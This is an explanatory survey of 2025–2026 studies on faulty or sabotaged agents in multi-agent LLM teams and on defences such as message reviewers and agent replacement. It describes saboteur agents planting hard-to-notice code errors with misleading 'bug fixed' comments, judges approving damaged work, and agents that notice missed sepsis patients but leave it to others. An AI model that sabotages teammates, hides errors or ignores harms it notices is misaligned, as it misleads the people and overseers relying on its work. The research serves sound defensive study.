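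Semantic errors, which leave code runnable but wrong, did more harm on average than syntactic ones. Semantic errors injected with AutoInject lowered the average score of the six GPT-3.5 teams on the Python problems from 64.7 to 39.2, while syntactic errors lowered it to 47.8. The difference was greatest in Self-collaboration, which runs its code through an external compiler. It scored 76.2 without errors, 75.6 with syntactic errors and 40.9 with semantic errors. SPP and AgentVerse instead lost about six points more to syntactic errors than to semantic ones.

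A false comment can hide a semantic error. In one case, a function had to report whether an account balance ever fell below zero, but it returned "False" when that happened. A reviewing agent found the bug when the code had no comments, but approved the code after the wrong line was given a comment saying the bug had been corrected. Huang and colleagues found that such comments could mislead all six systems.

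Putting errors in more messages lowered scores more than putting more errors in each message. When AutoInject altered 20% of the lines in 20% of the faulty agent's messages, the average score was 60.6. The score fell to 47.5 when it altered 20% of the lines in 60% of the messages, and to 53.8 when it altered 60% of the lines in 20% of the messages. Three of the systems did slightly better with 60% of the lines altered than with 40%, apparently because teammates noticed the badly damaged code and asked for a new version.

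A faulty agent that gives instructions can do more damage than one that carries them out. When Huang and colleagues used AutoTransform to make Camel's Assistant faulty, the team scored 29.3% on the Python problems. When they applied it to the User, which instructs the Assistant, the team scored 25.3%. MetaGPT scored 26.8% with a faulty engineer and 22.0% with a faulty product manager. These differences are only seven or eight problems out of 164. AgentVerse showed a similar pattern in a test with two faulty agents. Under AutoTransform, the team answered seven of the 50 arithmetic questions correctly with a faulty solver and critic, but only one with a faulty solver and planner.

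Hierarchies did well in the main experiment, but it made only debaters and solvers faulty, never the judge. A hierarchy may do much worse when the interference is in the judge's prompt.

Sometimes an added error improved the result. In one Camel run, a program for Fibonacci numbers already returned the wrong value for the first number. AutoInject added a second mistake below it. A teammate noticed only the added mistake and asked for a correction, but the programmer fixed both. In MAD, where two debaters built on the same model can get stuck repeating themselves, an obvious error sometimes restarted the discussion. The largest gain was 12.1%, for MAD with GPT-3.5 on ranking replies. AutoTransform improved results in only one setting, probably because its errors are meant to be hard to notice.

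### The Challenger and the Inspector

Huang and colleagues then tried two ways of adding review to the weaker structures. The Challenger adds to every agent's profile a warning that a saboteur is taking part and a requirement to label each incoming message "safe" or "unsafe" before starting its own work. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts every message. It reads the conversation so far and the newest message, and rewrites the message if it finds a deliberate error.

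Self-collaboration's scores on the Python problems were:

| Added review | No fault | AutoTransform | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Challenger | 74.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Inspector | 76.4 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 76.8 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

With AutoTransform, the clean score is 76.2, the damaged score is 43.3 and the defended score with both kinds of review is 75.0:

recovery rate = (75.0 − 43.3) / (76.2 − 43.3) = 31.7 / 32.9 = 96.4%

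The number of problems the team solved fell from 125 to 71, then rose to 123. The same calculation gives 83% for the Challenger alone and 95% for the Inspector alone. For AutoInject, the rates are 88% for the Challenger, 76% for the Inspector and 93% for both. Neither kind of review is consistently better, so using both is safer, but it requires a check by every recipient and another by the Inspector.

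These are high rates for a simple addition, especially since a one-sentence warning about unreliable colleagues had almost no effect in UnCoBench. One likely reason is that the Challenger requires an agent to judge each message, so the agent can't read the warning and carry on as before. The reviewers also had an advantage because their prompts told them to look for deliberate errors, and the errors were deliberate. The rates may not hold when prompt text is deleted or shuffled, and an Inspector built on the same model as its teammates may miss the same errors they do.

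The Challenger slightly lowered the score when nothing was wrong, by 1.6 points, or about three problems. More discussion is no substitute for a reviewer. In Camel, under AutoInject, conversations that produced a wrong program lasted 11.6 rounds on average, compared with 8.9 for those that produced a correct one.

### When the reviewer's own prompt is damaged

In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) injected 15 kinds of fault into three systems, each run with GPT-5 and with DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT's agents wrote Python programs, working in a linear sequence. Camel's two agents shopped on a simulated website. Table-Critic's agents answered questions about tables in a loop. A generator proposes an answer and a judge checks it. If the judge finds a mistake, other agents criticize and revise the answer.

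Four of the faults damage prompts. *Role ambiguity* adds a conflicting role to an agent's system prompt, such as making a developer also the tester. *Blind trust* tells an agent to accept everything a particular teammate sends it as true. The other two alter the user's request, which all the agents share. *Instruction logic conflict* adds incompatible requirements, and *instruction ambiguity* replaces precise words with vague ones, such as changing "Sort by revenue descending" to "Organize the data appropriately".

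Jia and colleagues measured the share of normally solved tasks that a team still solved with the fault present. Unlike a recovery rate, this score is measured without adding a countermeasure. The ranges below cover both models and, in the last row, both faults.

| Prompt fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Role ambiguity | 24.0–31.7% | 79.3–91.1% |
| Blind trust | 0% | 6.3–70.6% |
| Conflicting or vague request | 13.7% or less | 16.7–40.5% |

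Camel still completed between 61.1% and 69.9% of its tasks under role ambiguity, but none under blind trust. Table-Critic's loop also helped with faulty plans, which Jia and colleagues injected by altering an agent's output. When a plan was impossible to carry out, Table-Critic still completed more than 89% of its tasks, while MetaGPT completed as few as 43.8%.

These results are plausible because a loop gives an agent another chance to catch an error before the team delivers its answer. But MetaGPT wrote programs and Table-Critic answered questions about tables, so some of the difference may come from the tasks. The scores for vague requests are also hard to interpret, because if the only instruction to sort by revenue disappears, the team has to guess or ask the user. A low score could mean that the agents were careless or that they had no way to know.

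MetaGPT did have one useful protection, a pool of earlier messages that all agents can read, so a later agent can look up what an intermediate message left out. When Jia and colleagues removed essential information from an agent's output, MetaGPT kept more than 90% of its tasks, while Camel, which has no such pool, kept about 67%. A pool would also help the shop's coder if it held the original specification and the coder read it.

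Table-Critic's results under blind trust range widely because GPT-5, usually the stronger model, did far worse than DeepSeek-V3. Jia and colleagues told the judge to trust the generator unconditionally, then put errors into the generator's reasoning. The team kept 70.6% of its tasks with DeepSeek-V3 but only 6.3% with GPT-5. In nearly all of GPT-5's failures, the judge followed its damaged prompt and approved the answer, so the revision never began. DeepSeek-V3 often disobeyed the prompt and checked anyway.

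Huang and colleagues saw a milder form of this. AutoTransform lowered the performance of GPT-3.5 teams by 11.4 points on average and that of GPT-4o teams by 18.2. The GPT-3.5 agents tended to lose track of their sabotage instructions as teammates asked for corrections, while the GPT-4o agents kept following them. Each comparison involves only two models, but together they suggest that obedience makes a model a better reviewer if its prompt is sound, but a worse one if the prompt has been damaged.

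Stronger models helped when agents could check a teammate's wrong output against other information. After Jia and colleagues inserted invented facts into messages, MetaGPT still completed 45.3% of its tasks with GPT-5 and 23.3% with DeepSeek-V3, because GPT-5 more often checked the messages against the original task.

In some runs, an agent recognized that its instructions conflicted but couldn't resolve the conflict because it had no way to ask the user which one to follow. Jia and colleagues recommend adding brief checks between the steps of a linear team and comparing several independent sources before an agent acts, but they did not test either measure.

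### Why an available reviewer may not review

Agents may not correct one another's errors even when the team's structure is sound and their prompts are intact. *MASIF* (2026) classifies how teams deal with errors at intermediate steps, such as failed tool calls and wrong actions. The agent that made the error corrected it in 20.3% of cases and worked around it in another 14.3%. A managing agent intervened in 9.8%, and a teammate without a managing role compensated for the error in only 1.4%.

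One explanation is diffusion of responsibility, a term from social psychology for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) tested whether this happens in teams of Claude models. It followed up on *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026), which found that teams got more done than single agents on 12 tasks but followed ethical standards less closely.

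In Srinivasan and colleagues' main task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. The agents had to miss one of these targets, because each treatment cost $4,000 and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of those cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which alone averaged $1,080 per patient across the test group.

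In one experiment, either a single agent wrote a program to detect sepsis, or a project manager divided the work among eight coders who had no direct contact with one another. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. No prompt was false or damaged, but each coder had a narrow assignment. A teammate could run the program and notice that it misses patients.

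Srinivasan and colleagues had another LLM read the transcripts and record whether any agent ran the complete program on real data, whether any agent noticed that it was missing patients, and whether any agent then tried to fix it. The LLM had to support each finding with a quotation. Mythos Preview teams did each of these less often than single agents. Some agents that noticed the problem said that someone else should fix it, some argued that it needed no fixing, and others said nothing.

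Averaged over the five models, single agents caught 24.1 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams did. Statistically adjusting for the three behaviours reduced the difference to 3.9 points, so the behaviours account for about 84% of it. Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the team designs at random but only observed the behaviours, so this percentage is a measure of association, and the share the behaviours caused may be higher or lower.

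They then changed how the teams worked. The table shows the average change in the safety score, in points, compared with the original team. For sepsis, the score is the share of cases caught. For a second task, recommending news articles, it is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Written safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
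| Named safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Specification and lead | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The group chat let all nine agents discuss problems, but its effect on the sepsis task ranged from a gain of 54 points with Mythos Preview to a loss of 3 points with Opus 4.6. Srinivasan and colleagues required a reviewer to approve each coder's work. They tried using separate reviewers, having coders review one another, and having the manager review everything. None of these arrangements consistently closed the gap, even when they prompted reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't work either.

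In the most reliable change, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system, shared it with every coder, and named one coder as safety lead. The lead had to make sure that the assembled program met the safety goal and could edit any file to do so. In the shop team, this would mean giving the tester the full specification, responsibility for the finished function and permission to correct the coder's work.

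Making every agent responsible for checking worked well with the Challenger, so shared responsibility doesn't always fail. Whether it works may depend on where the error appears. In Self-collaboration, a recipient could find the planted error in the message it received. In the sepsis task, each module could look acceptable on its own, and someone had to run the assembled program to see how many patients it missed.

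The specification seems to have worked differently. It hardly changed how often agents tested the program or noticed missed patients, and the three behaviours accounted for only 6% of its benefit. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the coders more cautious in their own decisions. This improves safety but doesn't show that agents checked each other's work better, since a program that treats everyone catches every case even if no agent finds an error.

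Diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap in the news task, where the three behaviours accounted for about 16% of the single agent's advantage, just short of statistical significance. Agents noticed the harm in about 7% of the original teams' runs, compared with 27% in the sepsis task. With both the specification and the lead, four of the five models came within a few points of a single agent, but Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind.

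## Which answer prevails when two agents disagree

Suppose the shop team's tester does try a cancelled order, and the coder's function returns 30 where the specification requires 15. If the tester reports this and the coder accepts the correction, the team delivers a correct function. But the coder's prompt doesn't mention cancelled orders, so the coder may reply that its function is right, and the tester may then accept that answer and change the test. Messages between agents can therefore spread the affected agent's error to the others as well as correct it.

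### Harmful and beneficial revision

A harmful revision is an agent changing a correct answer to a wrong one after reading a teammate's message. A beneficial revision is the reverse. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, measure each as a share of the answers that could change in that direction. If h is the share of correct first answers that become wrong, and b is the share of wrong first answers that become correct, then:

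net change = b × (wrong first answers) − h × (correct first answers)

The exchange raises accuracy only if the share of correct first answers is below b / (b + h), which is two thirds when b = 20% and h = 10%. The table applies these rates to two hypothetical teams that each answer 100 questions.

| Team | Correct at first | Wrong at first | Beneficial revisions | Harmful revisions | Correct at the end |
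|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40 | 60 | 12 | 4 | 48 |
| Strong | 80 | 20 | 4 | 8 | 76 |

Agents in both teams are twice as likely to fix a wrong answer as to abandon a correct one. The strong team still ends with four fewer correct answers, because it has few wrong answers to fix.

*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports how GPT-4o-mini changed its answers when it read another agent's draft. On 150 database queries, it corrected 14 of its 92 wrong answers and spoiled 12 of its 58 correct ones, a net gain of two. On 200 HotpotQA questions, it corrected 8 of 41 and spoiled 21 of 159, a net loss of 13. It corrected a larger share of its wrong answers on HotpotQA and spoiled a smaller share of its correct ones, but still lost overall because it had far more correct answers to spoil.

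### Hiding, showing and reversing a message

Gong and colleagues studied two-agent teams in which a sender drafts an answer and a receiver reads the draft along with its own evidence, then gives the final answer. The receiver's evidence was either the full database schema or the passages needed to answer the question, so it was sufficient in principle. The researchers kept this evidence fixed and varied only the draft, which they replaced with a placeholder, showed as written, or rewrote to reach a different conclusion.

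The experiments used five benchmarks: BIRD (database queries), HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA (questions that combine facts from several passages), and DROP (reading comprehension). The five receivers were GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-Plus, and the main sender was GPT-4o-mini. The experiments did not interfere with the sender's prompt, so its errors were ordinary mistakes. But a wrong draft still puts false information in the receiver's prompt, whatever caused the error.

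A receiver counted as able to answer a question alone if it was correct in at least two of three runs without the message. There were 2,667 such cases across all receivers and benchmarks. When the receivers saw the message, they answered 297 of these (11.1%) incorrectly. The share ranged from 1 of 67 (1.5%) for GPT-4o-mini on 2WikiMultihopQA to 24 of 75 (32%) for Kimi K2.6 on BIRD.

These shares understate the danger of a wrong draft, because they include questions for which the draft was correct. Of the 279 overrides where Gong and colleagues could check the draft, 250 followed a wrong one. In a separate run that used only wrong drafts on HotpotQA, GPT-4o-mini gave up 17 of 64 correct answers and DeepSeek-V3.2 gave up 10 of 64. Kimi K2.6 gave up only 3 of 70, although it had the worst result of any receiver on BIRD.

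Gong and colleagues audited 82 overrides and found that in 77 (94%), the receiver had adopted the sender's specific wrong answer. Even if each question had only five plausible wrong answers, chance would produce such a match about 20% of the time, so confusion alone doesn't explain the result.

On the four benchmarks other than DROP, receivers who read messages corrected 202 of 966 wrong answers but changed 274 of 2,184 correct answers to wrong ones. At those rates, the limit b / (b + h) is about 63%. The receivers were already above it, at 69% correct, so they had a net loss of 72 correct answers. On DROP, where more than four in five drafts were correct, messages helped four of the five receivers. Over all five benchmarks, gains and losses nearly cancelled, with an average change of −0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4.1 to +3.3).

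The rewritten messages show how closely a receiver follows the conclusion it reads. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's accuracy in percent. The evidence is the same in every column.

| Questions | No message | Original draft | Reversed draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, draft wrong | 57.4 | 37.0 | 66.7 |
| HotpotQA, draft correct | 90.8 | 96.0 | 57.0 |
| MuSiQue, draft wrong | 11.0 | 8.0 | 50.2 |
| MuSiQue, draft correct | 68.2 | 90.3 | 50.9 |

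Reversing a correct HotpotQA draft lowered the receiving agent's accuracy from 96.0% to 57.0%, compared with 90.8% when it received no message. Gong and colleagues found that reversal lowered accuracy in all 11 combinations of receiver and benchmark they tested.

Reversing a draft also changes some of its reasoning, so the researchers tried a smaller edit that changed only the final answer and at most one sentence stating it. With this edit, GPT-4o-mini abandoned 12 of 48 correct answers on MuSiQue, 9 of 81 on HotpotQA and 1 of 33 on BIRD. A bare conclusion may have less influence when the evidence is as structured as a database schema.

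### Why the receiver gives way

GPT-4o-mini gave up correct answers about as often when a wrong draft was attributed to a teammate as when it was not. Gong and colleagues presented the same wrong HotpotQA drafts as the work of a teammate, as the output of an unverified tool, and with no source, and the model gave up 17, 16 and 18 of 64 correct answers respectively. It still gave up 16 when they added an instruction that the evidence takes precedence over the draft, but only one when they hid the message.

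Answering before it saw the message didn't protect the receiver either. On BIRD, GPT-4o-mini replaced 17 correct answers with wrong ones when its second attempt included the message, but only two when it didn't, so the extra attempt was not the main cause.

Two annotators read 60 overrides in which DeepSeek-V3.2 or Kimi K2.6 had reasoned step by step. In nearly all of them, the receiver cited relevant evidence but followed the sender anyway. In one case, the question asked whether Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter was the director from the US. The passages described Wang as born in Hong Kong and Richter as born in Connecticut. DeepSeek-V3.2 repeated these facts, remarked that its teammate "oddly picks Wayne Wang", and then chose Wang "for consistency".

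Step-by-step reasoning did not reliably reduce such overrides when the sender had made the mistake itself. It worked much better when researchers had inserted the conflict, lowering DeepSeek-V3.2's override rate on HotpotQA from 45% to 9% and Kimi K2.6's from 15% to 1%. Experiments with planted errors can therefore make a defence look stronger than it is. An agent with a damaged prompt reasons its way to a wrong answer, so its errors may be more like the mistakes agents make on their own than like planted ones.

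### Naming the error or removing the message

A warning helped most when it identified the specific error. When Gong and colleagues told the receiver which piece of evidence the draft's answer conflicted with, the receiver's accuracy rose significantly on BIRD and MuSiQue. A general note that the message might contain errors helped less, and a warning that pointed to the wrong place didn't help. The hints in UnCoBench followed the same pattern. In both experiments, though, the researchers already knew where the error was.

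A team could instead delete drafts that look wrong. On BIRD, deleting a wrong draft raised accuracy by 10.9 points, while deleting a correct one lowered it by 20.7. Suppose a detector flags some drafts, and a share p of them really are wrong. This share is the detector's precision. Deleting the flagged drafts pays if:

p × 10.9 > (1 − p) × 20.7

This requires the detector to have a precision above about 66%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, deleting a wrong draft raised the score by only 1.7 points, while deleting a correct one lowered it by 25.4, so the detector would need a precision of about 94%.

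Gong and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the detector. Its precision was 91.8% on BIRD but only 35.0% on 2WikiMultihopQA, where 16 of 120 drafts were wrong. Deleting the flagged drafts raised accuracy from 40.0% to 46.0% on BIRD and lowered it from 74.2% to 73.0% on 2WikiMultihopQA. These changes fit the calculation, but each accuracy figure has a margin of error of seven or eight points.

Deleting a draft can also remove useful work. When Kimi K2.6 was the sender on MuSiQue, 87 of its drafts were wrong. These drafts lowered the receiver's score by 22.8 points on the 18 questions it could answer alone, but raised it by 19.1 points on the other 69. In most cases where a wrong draft helped, the correct answer appeared in the draft's reasoning.

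### One agent against several

Three other experiments put an agent among several peers. Qu and colleagues used simulated peers. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) had three live agents debate, and some teams combined different models. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) used ten copies of the same model. In all three experiments, each agent answered alone before seeing the others' answers. The experiments differ in what the agents read and what the researchers compared the outcome with.

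| Experiment | Messages the agent reads | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | One draft with reasoning | The same agent without the message |
| Qu and colleagues | Six answers without reasons | Six peers who disagree |
| Wynn and colleagues | Two answers with reasoning | The majority answer before debate |
| Bertalanič and Fortuna | Nine answers with shortened reasoning | Agents that revise alone |

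Qu and colleagues gave four small open-weight models 2,500 multiple-choice questions. In the baseline, three of six peers chose the correct answer and the other three each chose a different wrong one. When all six agreed on one wrong answer, harmful revision (from a correct answer to a wrong one) rose from 15.6% to 62.9%. When all six chose the correct answer, beneficial revision (from a wrong answer to the correct one) rose from 32.7% to 51.5%.

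Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. The increases in harmful and beneficial revision, 47 and 19 points, probably overstate the difference. The correct answer already had the most votes in the baseline, which left more room for harmful revision to grow than for beneficial revision. As Qu and colleagues point out, the questions that a model first got wrong were also likely to be harder. Qwen2.5-7B nearly always moved to a unanimous group's answer, with 95.5% harmful and 98.2% beneficial revision, while the rates for Gemma-2-9B were 18.4% and 5.0%.

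Giving one peer in the divided group a label such as "team leader" raised harmful revision from 15.6% to 20.6%. Labels made no detectable difference in Gong and colleagues' experiment, but the receivers there had a reasoned draft and their own evidence. An agent that sees only answer letters has little information besides the label.

Prompting models to think more made them less likely to change their answers, but no better at judging when they should. When Qu and colleagues asked models to reconsider the whole conversation, harmful revision under a unanimous wrong group fell from 63.9% to 41.2%, but beneficial revision under a unanimous correct group fell from 52.7% to 33.4%. Step-by-step reasoning also reduced both.

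Models sometimes make harmful revisions without seeing a peer's answer. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) describes a test in which a model started from an assigned correct answer to each of 500 questions. Accuracy fell by 15.6 points after the model reflected on the answer alone, by 67.0 after it saw a peer's wrong answer without reasons, and by 82.6 after it saw a wrong answer with reasons specific to the question. The assigned answer matched the model's own first answer on only 253 questions, and a model may be quicker to abandon an answer it didn't choose.

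Wynn and colleagues found that agents who could explain their answers to each other in live debate still switched from correct to incorrect answers more often overall than the reverse. They tested ten teams combining GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B over two rounds. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, accuracy after debate was 0.8 to 8.0 points lower than a simple vote on the first answers in all ten teams. It was lower in seven teams on MMLU, which covers school and professional subjects, and in four on grade-school mathematics. Many of these differences are within the margin of error. Agents were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it. Telling them they would receive a payoff for correct answers did not significantly reduce switching from correct to incorrect answers.

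The weakest team, three copies of Mistral-7B, fell from 33.6% to 24.4% on MMLU. A weak team has many wrong answers to correct, but most of the messages its members read are also wrong, so its revision rates are unlikely to match a strong team's. Weak agents do better when they receive messages from an accurate agent. On 2WikiMultihopQA, where 87% of the drafts it received were correct, GPT-4o-mini corrected 29 of its 53 wrong answers and changed only one of its 67 correct answers to a wrong one.

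Bertalanič and Fortuna compared debate with a control condition in which ten agents revised their own answers without seeing any others, and then voted. The control did better than three rounds of debate in all six pairings of model and benchmark, although the differences for Llama-3.1-8B were not statistically significant. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens.

The largest difference was for Ministral-3-8B on GSM-Hard, a set of arithmetic problems with unusually large numbers. Its agents abandoned 70.0% of their correct answers during debate and corrected 10.7% of their wrong ones. The team scored 20.7%, compared with 48.3% when the agents revised alone.

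Qwen2.5-7B had much better revision rates on the same problems, at 6.9% harmful and 18.8% beneficial. Its accuracy was 25.6% with a single unrevised answer, 58.8% after debate, and 61.0% when it revised its answer alone. A beneficial revision during debate is therefore weak evidence that a teammate corrected the error, since the agent might have found it on a second look.

Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute much of this conformity to training on human feedback, which can reward a model for agreeing with people. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo report the same pattern in models from four families before such training, and say the training partly reduces it. If they are right, models learn to follow a stated answer during pretraining, when they learn to continue text, and changing only the later training won't remove the conformity.

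### Advice addressed to one agent

In a standard debate, every agent sees every answer, but no agent is assigned to examine a particular one. Bao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Answer Sharing*, introduce a protocol called TrueMAD in which, before each revision, every agent writes a separate message to each teammate about that teammate's latest answer. The message can support a step, point out an error or ask a question. The recipient then revises its answer with these messages and everyone's answers in its prompt, but it can ignore the advice.

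Bao and colleagues tested four Qwen3-30B-A3B agents over five rounds on AIME (competition mathematics), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). They also tried three alternatives. One told the agents to evaluate their peers' reasoning critically. The other two made as many extra model calls as TrueMAD, one to write general notes on the group's answers and the other to critique the agent's own answer. The table shows the average accuracy of individual agents in the final round, in percent.

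| Protocol | AIME | GPQA-Diamond | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard debate | 29.8 | 54.1 | 77.9 |
| Instruction to be critical | 30.4 | 55.3 | 78.0 |
| General notes | 31.5 | 56.4 | 77.1 |
| Self-critique | 33.3 | 54.6 | 75.2 |
| TrueMAD | 35.4 | 58.0 | 79.3 |

On average, TrueMAD scored 3.62 points higher than standard debate for individual agents and 3.52 points higher for the majority answer. Instructing agents to be critical gained less than one point for individual agents. Comparison with the other alternatives suggests that TrueMAD's gain comes from making the advice specific to a particular answer. However, each protocol started from its own first-round answers, so part of the difference may be luck. AIME has only 90 questions, and the gain there is about five questions. TrueMAD also beat standard debate on AIME with GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, by 4.4 and 3.7 points.

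Bao and colleagues also measured the ratio of beneficial to harmful revision rates, b / h. On AIME, it rose from 0.85 in standard debate to 1.96 with TrueMAD. Discussion helps when accuracy is below b / (b + h), so this threshold rose from about 46% to 66%. Standard debate could still improve on a single agent's 23.1%, even though correct agents were more likely to switch to a wrong answer than wrong agents were to switch to the correct one, because there were many more wrong answers to revise.

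The advice adds 48 model calls to the 20 that produce the answers, because the four agents write 12 messages in total before each of four revisions. The agents' prompts were also intact, whereas an agent affected by interference would send all its teammates specific but mistaken objections. For example, a coder whose prompt lacks the line about cancelled orders could give the tester a detailed argument for counting them.

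### Working out the answer again before reading peers

*Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents DEAR, a protocol that prompts agents to re-derive the key steps before reading their teammates' answers. After every round, a text encoder measures how similar each pair of agents' conclusions and reasoning are. A small network uses these similarities to choose which teammates' answers go into each agent's next prompt, and another network adjusts how random the agent's output is. Wu and colleagues trained both networks by rewarding correct final answers and left the LLMs unchanged.

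With three agents on Qwen3-8B, DEAR averaged 72.3% on four mathematics benchmarks, and standard debate averaged 65.3%. On four question-answering benchmarks, the averages were 73.7% for DEAR and 65.5% for standard debate. DEAR used about a third as many tokens as standard debate in both cases. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on three mathematics benchmarks, DEAR averaged 62.6% and standard debate 49.3%.

Most of this gain probably comes from choosing the peers. When Wu and colleagues removed parts of DEAR one at a time, accuracy fell most without the network that selects whose answers to read. They left the instruction to re-derive in place, so the comparison doesn't show what the instruction adds. Other results give little reason to expect that it adds much. The agents in all three group experiments had already worked out their own answers, and many still abandoned correct ones. When Gong and colleagues'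 detector flagged a draft, a receiver that answered first and then reviewed the draft did about as well as one that never saw it.

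## Replacing an agent whose prompt is damaged

Suppose the shop team's tester persuades the coder to leave out cancelled orders. The average is now correct, but the coder's prompt still lacks the instruction to do so. If the coder next writes a function for monthly revenue, it will probably count cancelled orders, and a teammate will have to catch the same mistake again. To prevent this, the team has to repair the coder's prompt or replace the coder with an agent whose prompt is intact.

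In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 34 runs, the agents responded to the error, usually by replanning or retrying, but never fully removed the faulty belief or plan behind it. They typically changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the error, and the error then came back in another form. In 35 runs, returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task brief or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have followed it again. These are one model's judgments, and no human has checked them.

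### How MA-Mesh works

Lee and colleagues built MA-Mesh to withstand prompt chaos and other faults. The system replaces an agent when feedback fails to correct it. An LLM called the orchestrator first divides the task among agents and writes their role descriptions. It then gives each agent a proxy, which is a program that intercepts the agent's messages and can call an LLM to review other agents' work.

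The orchestrator also decides which proxies review which agents, and writes criteria for each reviewing proxy based on what that proxy's own agent needs. For example, when an architect agent designs a website, the back-end developer's proxy checks that the design covers server routes and data formats, while the front-end developer's proxy checks the page templates. If no teammate's proxy reviews an agent, the agent's own proxy does.

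In plain pseudocode, a proxy handles each request like this:

```
for the current agent, then up to R replacements:
    output = agent's answer to the request
    if no answer arrives in time:
        replace the agent and start the next round
    repeat N times:
        feedback = reviewers' objections to the output
        if there are no objections:
            return output
        output = agent's revision, given the request,
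                 its earlier output and the feedback
    replace the agent
return output
```

Engineers call switching from a faulty agent to a substitute "failover." A separate meta-agent, which does none of the task itself, creates the substitute. It gives the new agent a refined role description and the original inputs, but not the old agent's conversation. The new agent can run on the same LLM, since the fault was in the old agent's prompt.

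With N = 2 and R = 1, the shop team might go through these steps:

1. The coder, whose prompt lacks the line about cancelled orders, writes the function that returns 30.
2. The tester's proxy has the criterion that the function must follow every rule in the specification. It objects that the third order was cancelled, so the result should be 15. The planner's proxy has no objection, because the plan lists only the steps of the calculation.
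3. The coder replies that its instructions ask for the mean of all orders, and returns the same function with more comments.
4. The tester's proxy objects again, and the coder merely renames the function.
5. The meta-agent creates a new coder. It works from the orchestrator's specification of the team, which includes the missing rule, and tells the new coder to check which orders count.
6. The new coder returns 15, and neither proxy objects.

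A more compliant coder would have accepted the first correction. MA-Mesh would have kept that coder and its damaged prompt, because it resets the count of failed reviews with each request. The procedure also never reviews an agent's last revision, so it replaces the first agent even if that revision is right. If the last substitute also fails its reviews, the team continues with an unchecked output.

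In an example from the experiments, prompt chaos damaged an architect's role description. The architect then specified a data file called "rules.txt" instead of "automation_rules.txt" and left out a required field. The meta-agent wrote a new description that required the architect to match the names, counts and formats in the task exactly, and the next design was correct.

### Checking messages or replacing their source

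Lee and colleagues compared MA-Mesh with the Challenger and Inspector, which check and correct messages but never replace an agent. They used four benchmarks: GUI development (21 desktop programs with graphical interfaces), 20 web applications, GAIA (questions that require web search and other tools), and GPQA-Diamond (science questions). The score is the average share of automated tests passed for the programs and the share of correct answers for the questions. Every agent ran on gpt-4.1-mini, and each score is an average of three trials.

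Prompt chaos affected a fifth of the agents by default, and at least one in every run. For each affected agent, the researchers chose one kind of damage and applied it to its prompt in every call. They either replaced 60% of the words with random characters, deleted 60% of the words, or shuffled the words within each line. This damage is much heavier than one missing line. A separate test applied the same edits to agents' outputs instead of their prompts, and another terminated agents at random.

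The table gives scores in percent. "Found" is the share of affected agents that the system identified.

| Benchmark and protection | No fault | Prompt chaos | Found | Output corruption | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI, Challenger + Inspector | 68.1 | 19.3 | 29% | 47.4 | 86% |
| GUI, MA-Mesh | 75.3 | 65.3 | 84% | 67.9 | 82% |
| Web, Challenger + Inspector | 45.3 | 12.5 | 31% | 14.0 | 75% |
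| Web, MA-Mesh | 59.7 | 53.1 | 94% | 54.1 | 75% |
| GAIA, Challenger + Inspector | 30.1 | 20.8 | 62% | 17.6 | 99% |
| GAIA, MA-Mesh | 32.7 | 26.5 | 83% | 29.1 | 92% |
| GPQA, Challenger + Inspector | 65.2 | 52.4 | 52% | 51.7 | 96% |
| GPQA, MA-Mesh | 67.7 | 62.5 | 81% | 61.1 | 98% |

On all four benchmarks, the Challenger and Inspector found corrupted outputs far more often than damaged prompts. A reviewer can see that a message is scrambled without knowing the sender's job. But an agent with a scrambled prompt can still write fluent text, and a reviewer needs to know what the agent was supposed to produce to recognize that the text is wrong. Role-specific criteria give the reviewer some of that knowledge.

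The two systems had different workflows, which explains part of the gap between their scores. Comparing both protections on the same team, MetaGPT, is fairer. MetaGPT scored 70.5% on GUI development when there was no fault.

| Protection added to MetaGPT | Prompt chaos | Recovery rate | Output corruption | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6 | | 22.6 | |
| Challenger + Inspector | 19.3 | −5% | 47.4 | 52% |
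| MA-Mesh | 56.9 | 72% | 59.1 | 76% |

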